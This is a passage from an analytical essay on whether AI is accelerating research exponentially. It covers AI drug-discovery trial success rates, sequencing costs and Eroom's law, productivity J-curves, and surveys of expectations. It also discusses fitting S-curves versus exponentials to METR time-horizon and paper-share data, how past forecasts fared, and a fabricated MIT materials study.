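| Ordinary drugs according to the FDA | about 70% | about 33% |

PitchBook expects AI to raise a drug's overall chance of success from about 8% to 18%. That is a factor of 2.25, close to the product of the Phase I and Phase II advantages over PitchBook's own industry average. With the FDA's figures as the baseline, the same calculation gives a factor of only about 1.5. The 2024 analysis found no advantage in Phase II because it used 40% as the normal success rate. If only the Phase I advantage is real, about 1.2 times as many drugs would succeed.

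The sample is also tiny. According to BioSpace, AI-focused biotechs had completed just ten clinical trials when PitchBook wrote its report. If those ten were the Phase II trials behind the 40% success rate, four succeeded. Ten trials of ordinary drugs, with a 29% success rate, would produce at least four successes about a third of the time. Ren Feng, Insilico's co-chief executive, said that AI-developed drugs haven't yet shown a higher clinical success rate, mainly because too few have completed late-stage trials.

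*AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) describes a paper in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* that called AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". The paper's main criticism is that AI has become good at finding drug candidates but has done little to show that they will work in the human body. Venture capitalists have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade, but very few of the resulting drugs have got past Phase II. Drug development takes a long time, but the paper points out that many AI proponents had promised to shorten it.

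Poor data could be the underlying problem. Cell data are often too messy or sparse to train a useful model, and a better algorithm can't recover information that was never measured. Michael Levitt, who shared the 2013 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, said at a Shanghai conference that there are good computer models for atoms and proteins but none for patients. If he is right, AI will keep producing promising molecules much faster than it improves their chances in Phase II trials.

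#### The timetable for rentosertib

Insilico's drug rentosertib has got further than most. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and AI helped find both the protein it blocks and the molecule. According to *AI in drug discovery* (Singh, 2026), going from identifying the protein to a preclinical candidate took 18 months instead of the usual three to four years.

Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that patients in the Phase IIa trial who took 60 mg once a day could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air after 12 weeks. This is encouraging because the disease normally reduces lung capacity. But the trial had only 71 patients, split into several groups, and 12 weeks is a short time for a disease that people have for years.

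The first patient in the Phase III trial received a dose on September 9, 2026. The trial will treat 320 patients at 47 sites in China for 52 weeks each, and City News Service reports that it should run until the end of 2029. Insilico Medicine (2026) quotes the lead investigator, Zuojun Xu, as expecting approval three to four years after Phase III starts if things go well. Three years would be September 2029, before the trial is due to end, so approval in 2030 looks more realistic.

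This last stretch takes at least twice as long as the 18 months of early discovery, and AI can do little to shorten most of it. Measuring the effects of 52 weeks of treatment takes at least 52 weeks. AI might help find patients sooner or analyse the data, but the investor Bijan Salehizadeh doubts it will help with the expensive part, setting up and running a trial at hundreds or thousands of sites.

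Another drug that could be called "AI-discovered" may reach patients earlier. The FDA is due to decide on zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, in early 2027. Nimbus discovered it using physics-based simulation together with machine learning, so people already disagree about whether the label fits. They have not agreed how much AI a drug's discovery must involve to qualify. If companies apply the label more loosely as it becomes fashionable, the number of drugs called AI-discovered will grow faster than AI's contribution to them.

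### DNA sequencing became cheaper, and new drugs did not

Biology has already had one exponential improvement, in the cost of sequencing a human genome. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, that cost fell from about $95 million in 2001 to about $525 in 2022. This is a factor of about 180,000, or a halving every 14 months on average, although much of the fall came in a few years after 2007.

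New medicines, by contrast, became more expensive to develop. Scannell and colleagues (2012), in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, found that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, which is Moore's law backwards. Tools other than sequencing had improved too. A chemist in the 1990s could make hundreds of times as many molecules a year as one in the early 1980s.

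The bottleneck formula explains part of this. If sequencing made up 5% of the cost of a drug, free sequencing would yield only about 5% more drugs for the same money. Scannell and colleagues also suspected that companies had come to rely on screening huge numbers of molecules against targets that gave little information about the disease. If so, faster screening mostly finds more molecules that fail in patients.

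*Breaking Eroom's Law* (Ringel et al., 2020) found that after 2010 the number of new drugs per dollar stopped falling and rose slightly, and attributed this partly to better genetic information about which proteins to target. Cheap sequencing may therefore have helped drug development after all, but years late and by a very small fraction of the fall in its cost. It reached patients faster through uses that a count of new drugs leaves out, such as prenatal tests, the choice of cancer treatments and the tracking of COVID-19 variants.

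AI could do better than sequencing because it can help with more than one step. It can propose the target, design the molecule, plan the trial and write the application. But the comparison shows that smooth exponential improvement in a research tool is poor evidence of exponential progress in medicines.

### Slow adoption and the productivity J-curve

Even a finished product has little effect until people have learned to use it well. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." US output per hour had grown by about 1.5% a year since the early 1970s, even though companies were spending heavily on computers. This became known as the productivity paradox.

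The effect did arrive between 1995 and 2004, when output per hour grew by about 2.8% a year, and economists attribute much of the improvement to computers and the internet. Over the following decade, growth fell back to about 1.3% a year. Ten years at 2.8% instead of 1.5% made output per hour about 14% higher than it would otherwise have been, which is a large gain but not a lasting exponential. People who think AI's effects are on their way often cite Solow's remark, but what happened after he made it suggests that those effects could also be temporary.

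Electricity took even longer. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories around 1900 and reached half about two decades later (Paul David, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, 1990). At first, many owners replaced a steam engine with one big motor. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) explains why productivity can even appear to fall at first. A new general-purpose technology requires investment in areas such as training, new procedures and better-organised data. Statistics include the cost of this work but mostly miss what it creates.

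For example, a company's 100 employees might produce goods worth $10 million a year. If the company moves ten of them to redesigning its work around AI and sales drop to $9 million, official productivity falls by 10%, although the ten employees have created something valuable. If all 100 are back at their old jobs two years later and produce $12 million, official productivity is 20% above where it started. The whole gain appears in the statistics as greater efficiency because the investment was never recorded. On a chart, productivity dips and then climbs above its starting point, like the letter J.

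When Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson corrected for such hidden investment in computer hardware and software, US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than in the official figures. This gap is large, but it built up over decades. The correction also doesn't help predict whether a particular dip will turn into a J-curve, because a company that wastes its money on AI will see the same drop in sales, with no recovery afterwards.

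Some evidence suggests that people benefit very differently from the same technology. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (*The AI expectations gap*, 2026) asked people how long a task that suits AI takes them with its help. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% said it takes a quarter of the time or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. The staff have larger AI budgets and often try models before release (IT之家, *Anthropic 内部调查*). Both figures are self-reports, which METR's trial with programmers showed to be unreliable. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, thinks the company is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in using AI. If so, other companies should report similar savings by about the spring of 2028.

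### What insiders and the public expect

In the August 2026 surveys, 91% of the 1,334 Anthropic employees who responded expected that AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Among 10,980 US adults, the share was 39%, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. It was 44% when the polling company Morning Consult surveyed another 7,613 adults in September. With so many respondents, a five-point rise is too large to be sampling error. The Navier–Stokes announcement also came in September, but the surveys can't show what changed people's minds.

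Anthropic employees and the US public mostly agree about what AI can do now but disagree about how fast it will improve. About a quarter of each group thinks a current system could design, carry out and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*. Nine in ten employees expect AI to be able to do such a study on its own by 2027, compared with 38% of the public. Depending on the task, 19% to 40% of US adults think AI will never be able to do it, but at most 2% of employees do.

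TecnoAndroid argues that if access to better models explained the gap, the groups should also disagree about the present. This is reasonable but not decisive, because employees may have seen how much their internal models improved over a year, which would affect their view of the trend more than of today's products. They also work for a company whose value depends on these expectations, and people who doubt that AI will improve quickly are less likely to apply there.

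The question was about what AI will be able to do, not when a discovery would affect anyone's life. But Sacher and colleagues' data allow a guess about the economy. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's researchers used the median answers to calculate implied growth in US gross domestic product for 2030 of 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for the staff. Actual growth in 2025 was 2.2%. At 17.1% a year, the economy would double in less than four and a half years, instead of about 32 at the 2025 rate.

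The public's answers therefore imply much faster growth than the country has now, so it is hard to argue that most people have failed to notice what is coming. But they may not have thought through what their answers about tasks and time savings mean for the whole economy, since few people have an intuition for 5.4% growth.

### What would prove the claim wrong

Proponents can explain why nobody sees the effects yet, but their explanation isn't evidence that research is growing exponentially. Suppose someone gives exponential growth a 50% probability. If research is growing exponentially, there is a 95% chance of no visible effect by 2026, because of the delays. If it isn't, the chance is 99%. Seeing no effect should then lower the probability of exponential growth from 50% to 49%. Unchanged daily life is therefore very weak evidence against exponential growth, and it doesn't support the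 claim even if proponents expected it.

Seeing no effect in everyday life becomes informative once the expected delays have passed. Suppose there is a 20% chance of seeing no effect by 2037 if research is growing exponentially, and a 95% chance if it isn't. If people still see no effect by then, the probability of exponential growth should fall from 50% to about 17%. This test requires proponents to state in advance when the growth began, how fast output doubles and how long results take to reach everyday life. Noahpinion gives none of these for productivity, and Smith thinks it is "far too early to tell" how large the effect on productivity will be.

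For medicines, suppose useful research output began to double every 2.2 years at the start of 2026, early discovery takes a year, and trials and review take the 7.5 years assumed above. If growth starts in year T₀ with a doubling time d, output at a stage with delay L reaches twice its old level in year T₀ + L + d.

| Stage | Delay after the research | Yearly number has doubled by |
|---|---|---|
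| Good candidates ready for human trials | 1 year | early 2029 |
| Successful Phase II trials | 4 years | early 2032 |
| New drugs approved | 8.5 years | late 2036 |

The FDA has recently approved about 50 new drugs a year, so the last row means about 100 approvals in the year up to late 2036 and another doubling by the end of 2038. If AI also shortens the trials, both doublings should come earlier. If trial capacity can't grow that fast, approvals will fall short even though research sped up. A proponent who expects this should say so now and predict the number of good drug candidates instead, because otherwise any result in 2036 would fit the claim.

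The measure in the first row is available soonest but is the easiest to inflate, since a company can put weak candidates into trials. The Phase II success rate is a better check. Researchers would need about 140 completed trials to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true rate of 40% from the industry's 29% at the usual significance level. If AI doubled the success rate to 58%, about 20 trials would be enough. Wu Xiaoying, a consultant at Ernst & Young, said in July 2026 that the next two to three years would be the critical time for AI drug companies to prove themselves. By mid-2029 the data might therefore rule out a very large improvement, but probably not a moderate one.

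In May 2026, Jack Clark predicted that AI working with humans would make a Nobel-winning discovery within 12 months, according to AInauten's *AI will help make a Nobel prize-winning discovery within a year*. Prize committees often take decades to honour a discovery, so to judge the prediction in May 2027, people would have to agree on what counts as Nobel-worthy. One such discovery would also provide little evidence about growth.

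A forecasting project has written questions that are easier to settle. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel, LEAP, that has answered regular surveys about AI since June 2025, including one on scientific discovery. One question was what percentage of sales of recently approved US drugs will come from AI-discovered drugs and products derived from them. This measures medicines that patients receive, and weak drugs can't inflate it much because few people will buy them. It still needs an agreed definition of "AI-discovered", and it can't distinguish additional medicines from ones that companies would have found anyway.

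## Can early data tell an exponential from an S-curve?

Early data can rarely distinguish an exponential from an S-curve, because ordinary month-to-month variation hides the small gap between them. In February 2026, for example, three researchers fitted an S-curve to the length of tasks that AI can complete and concluded that growth had started to slow in June 2025. Newer models soon completed far longer tasks than the curve predicted.

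### Why early data don't reveal the ceiling

With ceiling K, early growth rate r and inflection point t₀, the S-curve formula can be written as

N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Multiplying the top and bottom by e^(r(t − t₀)) gives

N(t) = K · e^(r(t − t₀)) / (1 + e^(r(t − t₀)))

Long before the inflection point, e^(r(t − t₀)) is close to zero. The denominator is then close to 1, so

N(t) ≈ K · e^(−r·t₀) · e^(r·t)

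Well before its inflection point, a logistic S-curve with ceiling K and inflection time t₀ is approximately an exponential with growth rate r. Early data therefore determine r and the product K · e^(−r·t₀), but not K and t₀ separately. Doubling the ceiling and moving the inflection point one doubling time later leaves the product the same, so the early curve barely changes.

The S-curve lies below this exponential by exactly the fraction N/K, and its growth rate is below r by the same fraction. When N is 5% of the ceiling K, both gaps are 5%. If a field produces 500 results a year, a researcher would have to detect a difference of about 2.5% to tell a ceiling of 10,000 results a year from one of 20,000. This is even harder in practice because fitting a slightly lower r removes much of the gap.

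*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains that the situation reverses after the inflection point, when new data pin down the ceiling well and the early growth rate poorly. It also warns against assuming that growth follows the logistic formula. A quantity could grow exactly exponentially until it is halfway to its ceiling and only then slow down, so even perfect data from the first half would contain no information about the ceiling. Early data can be similarly uninformative when a technology spreads, because the first users often differ from everyone else. Data on the mathematicians who published AI-assisted proofs in the summer of 2026 may tell us little about colleagues who haven't tried using AI.

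Fitted S-curves also tend to level off too soon. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, warns that any fitting program will flatten the curve as early and as low as its settings allow, and that noisier data make this worse. Sandberg and colleagues found that before the real inflection point, the estimated one tends to fall close to the date of the forecast. Their best-known example is world oil production, which the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 would peak between 1985 and 2000. Others have kept predicting an imminent peak since, while production continued to rise.

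Waiting for more data solves the statistical problem but makes the forecast less useful. *Beyond S-curves* (2022) points out that an S-curve fit becomes reliable when most of the development has already happened.

### What happened with epidemics

In the spring of 2020, many researchers tried to predict when COVID-19 cases would peak. *Predictability* (Castro, Ares and colleagues, 2020) argues that no one can do this precisely while an epidemic is still spreading.

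A model of infection and lockdown was fitted to Spain's daily case numbers up to March 29, when growth had already visibly slowed. The model matched the past data well, but its 95% range for the following weeks included both a peak and continued exponential growth at a lower rate. It gave only a 26% probability that the measures in force would bring cases to a peak. Cases peaked around April 18, but this doesn't show that the forecast was wrong, because events with a 26% probability are common and Spain had tightened its lockdown on March 30.

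Better records would not have solved the problem, because the model still allowed very different futures when Castro and colleagues tested it on artificial case numbers with no errors or gaps. Adding more days of data didn't always narrow the range of possible futures either.

Their result also means that when the curve bends, growth may be approaching a ceiling or settling into a slower exponential. A few slow months for AI-assisted research would therefore not prove that it follows an S-curve.

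### Three curves through the same six points

Jin and colleagues, for example, report the monthly share of mathematics papers that disclose substantive AI use. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the six monthly shares has a slope of 0.443 a month, which corresponds to growth of 56% a month, or a doubling about every 1.6 months. Extended forward, the line passes 100% in early January 2027. No share can exceed 100%, so this growth has to slow by around the end of 2026, however good AI becomes.

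To fit an S-curve, it helps to choose the ceiling first. As *Electricity in international comparison* (2025) notes, the ratio N/(K − N) grows exponentially along the whole of an S-curve. Its logarithm is therefore a straight line:

ln(N / (K − N)) = r · (t − t₀)

The table compares the exponential with two S-curves fitted in this way. A ceiling of 30% might apply if AI suits only some branches of mathematics or if many users never disclose that they used it. A ceiling of 100% would require every author to use AI for the mathematics itself and to say so.

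| Month | Actual share | Exponential | S-curve, 30% ceiling | S-curve, 100% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.39% | 1.32% | 1.21% | 1.29% |
| April | 2.16% | 2.05% | 2.04% | 2.05% |
| May | 3.15% | 3.19% | 3.35% | 3.23% |
| June | 4.14% | 4.97% | 5.34% | 5.06% |
| July | 7.27% | 7.74% | 8.16% | 7.83% |
| August 1–20 | 14.09% | 12.06% | 11.75% | 11.94% |
| October (forecast) | – | 29% | 20% | 26% |
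| December (forecast) | – | 71% | 26% | 47% |
| March 2027 (forecast) | – | 267% | 29% | 78% |

In August the three curves are within about 0.3 percentage points of each other, and each misses the actual share by about 2 points. By December they range from 26% to 71%. The S-curve with the 30% ceiling reaches its inflection point in early September 2026, and the one with the 100% ceiling reaches it in late December.

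The S-curve with the higher ceiling fits slightly better, with a typical error of about 12% of the predicted share, compared with 15% for the lower one. The exponential fits best, at 11%, because growth was fastest in July and August and an S-curve's growth rate can only fall. But the exponential leads to an impossible share of 267%, so the quality of the fit is a poor guide to what happens next.

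Anyone who had tried this at the end of June would have reached the opposite conclusion. Monthly growth had fallen from 55% to 46% and then to 31%. An S-curve with a ceiling just under 7% and an inflection point in late May matches the first four shares to within 0.02 percentage points. That match is weak evidence, because a curve with three adjustable numbers can pass close to many sets of four points. July's share was already above that ceiling, and August's was about twice as high.

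AI use can also be measured without relying on authors to disclose it. In *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) trained a detector on images of passages from papers, because formulas lose much of their formatting when software extracts the text. In tests, it recognised 92% of proofs written by leading AI models and wrongly flagged 0.1% of human-written passages. In arXiv mathematics papers, the share of proofs it flagged rose from almost zero before 2023 to 17.6% in August 2026, and the share of prose it flagged rose to 23.1%, with both still accelerating.

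The detector can't identify who found a proof, since a mathematician may work out an argument and have AI write it up. But the agreement makes it less likely that the summer's rise came only from a change in disclosure habits. It also suggests that growth hadn't begun to slow by August, though it doesn't help locate the ceiling.

#### Counts and shares

The number of AI-assisted papers can keep growing after their share of all papers has levelled off, because the number equals the share multiplied by the total. If the share stayed at 30% while the total grew by 40% a year, the number of AI-assisted papers would also grow exponentially, by 40% a year.

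The share and the number of papers with substantive AI use grow at much more similar rates early on than later. From March to July, the share rose 5.2-fold and the number rose 6.4-fold. The two increases were close because total submissions grew by only 23%.

Incomplete months affect counts much more than shares. The number of these papers rose 34%, from 470 in July to 632 in Jin and colleagues' August data, which looks like a slowdown. But the August data cover only 20 days. At the same daily rate, the full month would have had about 980.

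Some counts also have upper limits. The number of problems solved from a fixed list can't exceed the length of the list, but nobody knows how many flaws remain in old software, so the count of newly found flaws could fall without warning.

### Time horizons, the best-tested case

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It measures capability, the first rung of the ladder, rather than research output, but it has the longest record of forecasts that people can now check.

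METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the calculation. METR pays experts in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable time, it uses an estimate. It then runs an AI system six times on each task and fits a curve to its success rate:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t, β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which p is 50%. This curve is also S-shaped, but it describes how success varies with task length, not growth over time.

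A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, which the AI usually finishes several times faster. The AI's chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.

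METR published the first results in March 2025 and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. When METR later expanded the test from 170 to 228 tasks, the doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days. But it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024, compared with 165 and 109 days on the old tasks. Changing the test therefore accounts for some of the faster growth (see table).

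| Model | Release | Horizon with the old tasks | Horizon with the new tasks | Confidence interval with the new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
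| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |

#### The S-curve that put the turning point in June 2025

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to 15 leading models from METR's original data, ending with OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The fitted curve's inflection point was June 6, 2025. They aimed to show that a plateau fitted the data about as well as an exponential, and didn't claim to have proved that progress was levelling off.

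In the old data, the models released just before and after June 2025 had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes. The ceiling would have been twice that, or roughly 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, which is not among the 15 models, had already scored 289 minutes on the old tasks, although its interval included 200.

Later models gave stronger evidence against the ceiling of 200 minutes. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026 (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). By November, GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). That is about 12 times the ceiling. METR had changed its tasks again by then, but even a large change in the test would not explain such a gap.

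Ge and colleagues also fitted a more complex model, which stays close to METR's exponential until early July 2026 and then levels off. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes would have given about ten hours by November 2026, so the new models were well above METR's original exponential as well as both S-curves. These results rule out a plateau in 2025, but growth could still level off later.

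#### Fitting hours or log-hours

METR and Ge et al. reached different conclusions partly because they measured errors differently. METR fitted its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, while Ge et al. fitted their S-curve to the horizon itself.

Suppose a curve predicts horizons of 10.8 minutes for GPT-4 and 148 minutes for GPT-5, compared with 5.4 and 138 minutes in the old data. A least-squares fit to the horizon squares the errors of 5.4 and 10 minutes, so the GPT-5 error counts about three times as much as the GPT-4 error. A fit to the logarithm of the horizon depends on the ratio of each prediction to the data. The GPT-4 prediction is too high by a factor of two and the GPT-5 prediction by only 7%, so the GPT-4 error counts almost 100 times as much.

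A fit in minutes or hours therefore depends mostly on the last few models. In the old data, the horizon rose fairly evenly from 94 to 173 minutes between April and November 2025, which looks like the middle of an S-curve. A fit to logarithms gives the early models as much weight as the later ones, so seven years of roughly steady doubling outweigh a few months of possible slowing.

Ge and colleagues' S-curve missed the horizons by about 5 minutes on average, and METR's exponential missed them by about 18. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair, because METR never tried to minimise errors in minutes.

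Fitting the logarithm of the time horizon seems better than fitting the horizon in minutes, because the uncertainty grows with the horizon. METR's intervals run from roughly half the estimate to twice the estimate, both for GPT-4 at a few minutes and for GPT-5 at several hours. A fit in minutes treats both estimates as if they were uncertain by the same number of minutes. However, a real slowdown takes longer to show up in a logarithmic fit.

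METR rejects a logistic (S-curve) fit partly because it has seen no slowing. This is the weaker of its two reasons, since an S-curve shows almost no slowing while it is far below its ceiling. The other reason is that small changes in early data can produce very different ceilings, which is a good argument against trusting any particular ceiling.

#### Does every doubling mean the same thing?

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) questioned METR's time-horizon scale. METR's calculation assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes people. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight line with a flexible curve, which better predicted the results of tasks left out of the fit.

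Their curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. Some of the impressive growth after GPT-4 may have needed only a modest improvement.

They don't dispute the overall trend, though. They also estimated each system's ability on a scale with no units of time, and after rescaling, these scores matched the logarithms of METR's time horizons almost perfectly. Ability on that scale rose roughly in a straight line while the time horizon grew exponentially. Neither scale is wrong, but the claim that AI is improving exponentially applies to task length and need not be true of ability.

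The relationship between task length and difficulty could also change for longer tasks. If tasks of one to four weeks are about equally hard for AI, a small improvement could make the time horizon jump from one week to four. If difficulty rises steeply instead, the horizon could stall while ability keeps growing at the same pace. Either would look like a change in the speed of progress.

#### The test ran out of hard tasks

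To estimate a model's limit, METR needs some tasks that the model can't do. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, and the interval for its estimated limit ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee therefore wasn't sure whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact. When METR added a result for Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* called for tasks that take people between 16 hours and five days.

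The November update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks. Faisal gives the new doubling time as about 3.6 months. The accuracy of this figure depends on how well METR knows how long the longer tasks take people, and METR relied mostly on estimates for these times even before the update. Of the 31 tasks in the previous version that took eight hours or more, only five had a measured human time.

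Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's tasks are contrived and that its sample of people is small and biased. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, objects to any use of human time to measure difficulty. If Witkin is right, all the horizons might be too long. METR thinks its times probably overestimate what an expert needs, because the people it pays know less about each task than someone doing the work in a regular job. But if every time were too long by the same factor, say three, every horizon would be too, and the doubling time wouldn't change.

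An error that grows with task length would distort the estimated doubling time. Suppose METR's figures are right for four-hour tasks but twice as long as they should be for 40-hour ones. A measured tenfold rise in the horizon would then actually be fivefold, and a measured doubling time of 3.6 months would actually be about 5.2 months.

AI does much worse on tasks that need judgement. In the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

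Naam calculates that AI completes 80% of real tasks that take a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Benchmark-based estimates of these task lengths are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. A constant 33-fold gap would only mean a delay of about five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace. But the gap at OpenAI has been growing. If this continues, AI is improving more slowly on real work than on METR's tasks, and exponential growth in the test results isn't enough to predict its progress on real work.

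### How several S-curves can add up to an exponential

A long exponential can consist of many S-curves. Suppose each new AI technique makes the time horizon ten times longer over two years and then stops helping. If a new technique arrives every two years, the horizon keeps growing tenfold every two years, doubling about every seven months. On a logarithmic scale, this looks like a straight line with slight waves. If the next technique doesn't arrive, the line goes flat, and no one could have predicted that from the earlier data.

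Ge and colleagues think AI progress may work like this. In their more elaborate model, capability is the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning, the extra training that teaches a model to work through a problem in steps before answering. OpenAI released the first model of this kind, o1-preview, in September 2024. Ge and colleagues estimate that gains from the underlying models passed their inflection point in November 2024, just as reasoning was starting to become the main source of progress, and that gains from reasoning would pass theirs in June 2026.

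They also proved a general result for any number of evenly spaced S-curves multiplied together. The product grows exponentially before the first inflection point. Its growth rate then declines step by step as each component levels off, and growth stops after the last one does. To keep the exponential going, new techniques have to appear about as fast as old ones run out. Ge and colleagues say that only someone who knows the field can judge whether to expect another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

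Epidemics can also grow in waves. *Forecasting* shows the spread of COVID-19 in the United States from March to July 2020 as two successive S-curves. A forecaster who fitted only the first would have predicted far too low a ceiling.

Computer chips are the most encouraging example of a lasting exponential. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, held for more than 50 years, according to The Indian Express's *How do you measure an AI boom?*. But Bloom and colleagues found that each doubling took more and more researchers. A long exponential may therefore depend on a steep rise in effort. AI companies are already increasing their research effort, and AI that does research could add to it, but more effort doesn't guarantee that there is a next technique to find.

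One possible test is whether the doubling time keeps getting shorter from one wave to the next. It should if AI is speeding up its own development. If the faster doubling since 2024 came from a single technique, growth should return to roughly its old pace once that technique is exhausted. The doubling time reported in November, 3.6 months or about 110 days, falls between METR's earlier figures of 89 days since 2024 and 131 days since 2023. METR used different tasks for these figures, so comparing them doesn't favour either explanation.

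### How the forecasts fared

Most people who made forecasts about AI over the past 18 months underestimated its progress. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, scored the forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record) were furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, it was already $100 billion in July.

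Todd's own forecast for FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics problems, was also too low. He predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September. A score of 32% means about one right answer for every two wrong ones, and 94% means about 16 right answers for every wrong one. This ratio of right to wrong answers is N/(K − N), which grows exponentially when N follows an S-curve, and his forecast for it was about five doublings too low.

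This record is a good reason to distrust forecasts of an imminent plateau when they rest only on a fitted curve. It also justifies expecting somewhat faster progress than the average forecaster does. But it is no reason to raise company leaders' forecasts, which were already a little too high.

We can also learn less about the shape of the growth from these errors than we might expect from their number. One development, such as the success of reasoning, can make hundreds of forecasts too low at once, which is closer to one surprise than to hundreds. An S-curve grows fastest in the middle in absolute terms, so someone who extrapolated from its slow start would have expected too little, just as with an exponential.

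At least one forecast was too high. Naam points out that in 2025 the AI Futures Project published a scenario in which AI would by now be completing programming tasks that take people months. The November figure was about a week. Both sides can therefore cite a forecast that the other got wrong.

The forecasts with results here also concern AI's abilities and the companies' revenue, and neither is a measure of research output.

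FrontierMath can't produce another surprise that large, because a score of 94% leaves only 6 percentage points to gain. Its curve will be almost flat from now on, even if AI's mathematical ability keeps growing as fast as before.

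## How can growth be measured early without being misled by hype?

Anyone measuring growth early should write down what counts as a result before the results arrive, then have independent experts check a sample. Three well-known claims about AI and science proved wrong or overstated because somebody had skipped a basic check. The corrections took a few days, about six months and more than two years.

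### The materials study that MIT disowned

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted a paper about a large US company that had supposedly given an AI tool to 1,018 materials scientists. The scientists specified the properties they wanted, and the tool proposed recipes. The paper reported 44% more new materials, 39% more patents and 17% more product prototypes. The debate had lacked evidence like this, which appeared to come from a randomised trial and followed AI's effect from discovery to product. Within weeks the paper had been mentioned in congressional testimony and in *Nature*.

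Charles Elkan, a computer scientist in San Diego, thought the tool sounded too good for its time and wondered why a company would keep it secret. He emailed two senior MIT economists on January 5, 2025, according to Dugan and Lahart in *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*. The economists took the case to the university's disciplinary committee in February. On May 16, MIT declared in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". That was about six months after the paper appeared and 131 days after Elkan's email.

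Elkan knew of only two US materials companies that employed so many scientists, Corning and 3M, and both denied running the experiment or sharing data. Toner-Rodgers told other students that the data were real and that he had faked only the agreement to use them. But Dugan and Lahart found that the number of research teams dropped from 421 in an April 2024 draft to 221 in a September draft.

*AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, a post on the blog The BS Detector by someone with a background in materials science, lists other warning signs. Every outcome improved, and nearly every test gave a clear answer, which is rare in a trial of this size. Few companies do research on such an even spread of materials, and one that did would be very unlikely to let a first-year student run a trial on its staff. The blogger noticed these signs only in hindsight and doubts that an economics journal's reviewers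 would have caught them.

A letter to the company might have settled the matter in a week, but the paper didn't name the company. Confidential data can still be useful if somebody other than the author has seen them. METR's findings about Anthropic also rest on data that the public can't see, but Anthropic opened its records to four outside researchers. A result that only its author can vouch for should stay out of any growth estimate. If four sound studies find a gain of 10% and a fabricated fifth reports 44%, the average rises to almost 17%.

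### The Erdős problems that already had solutions

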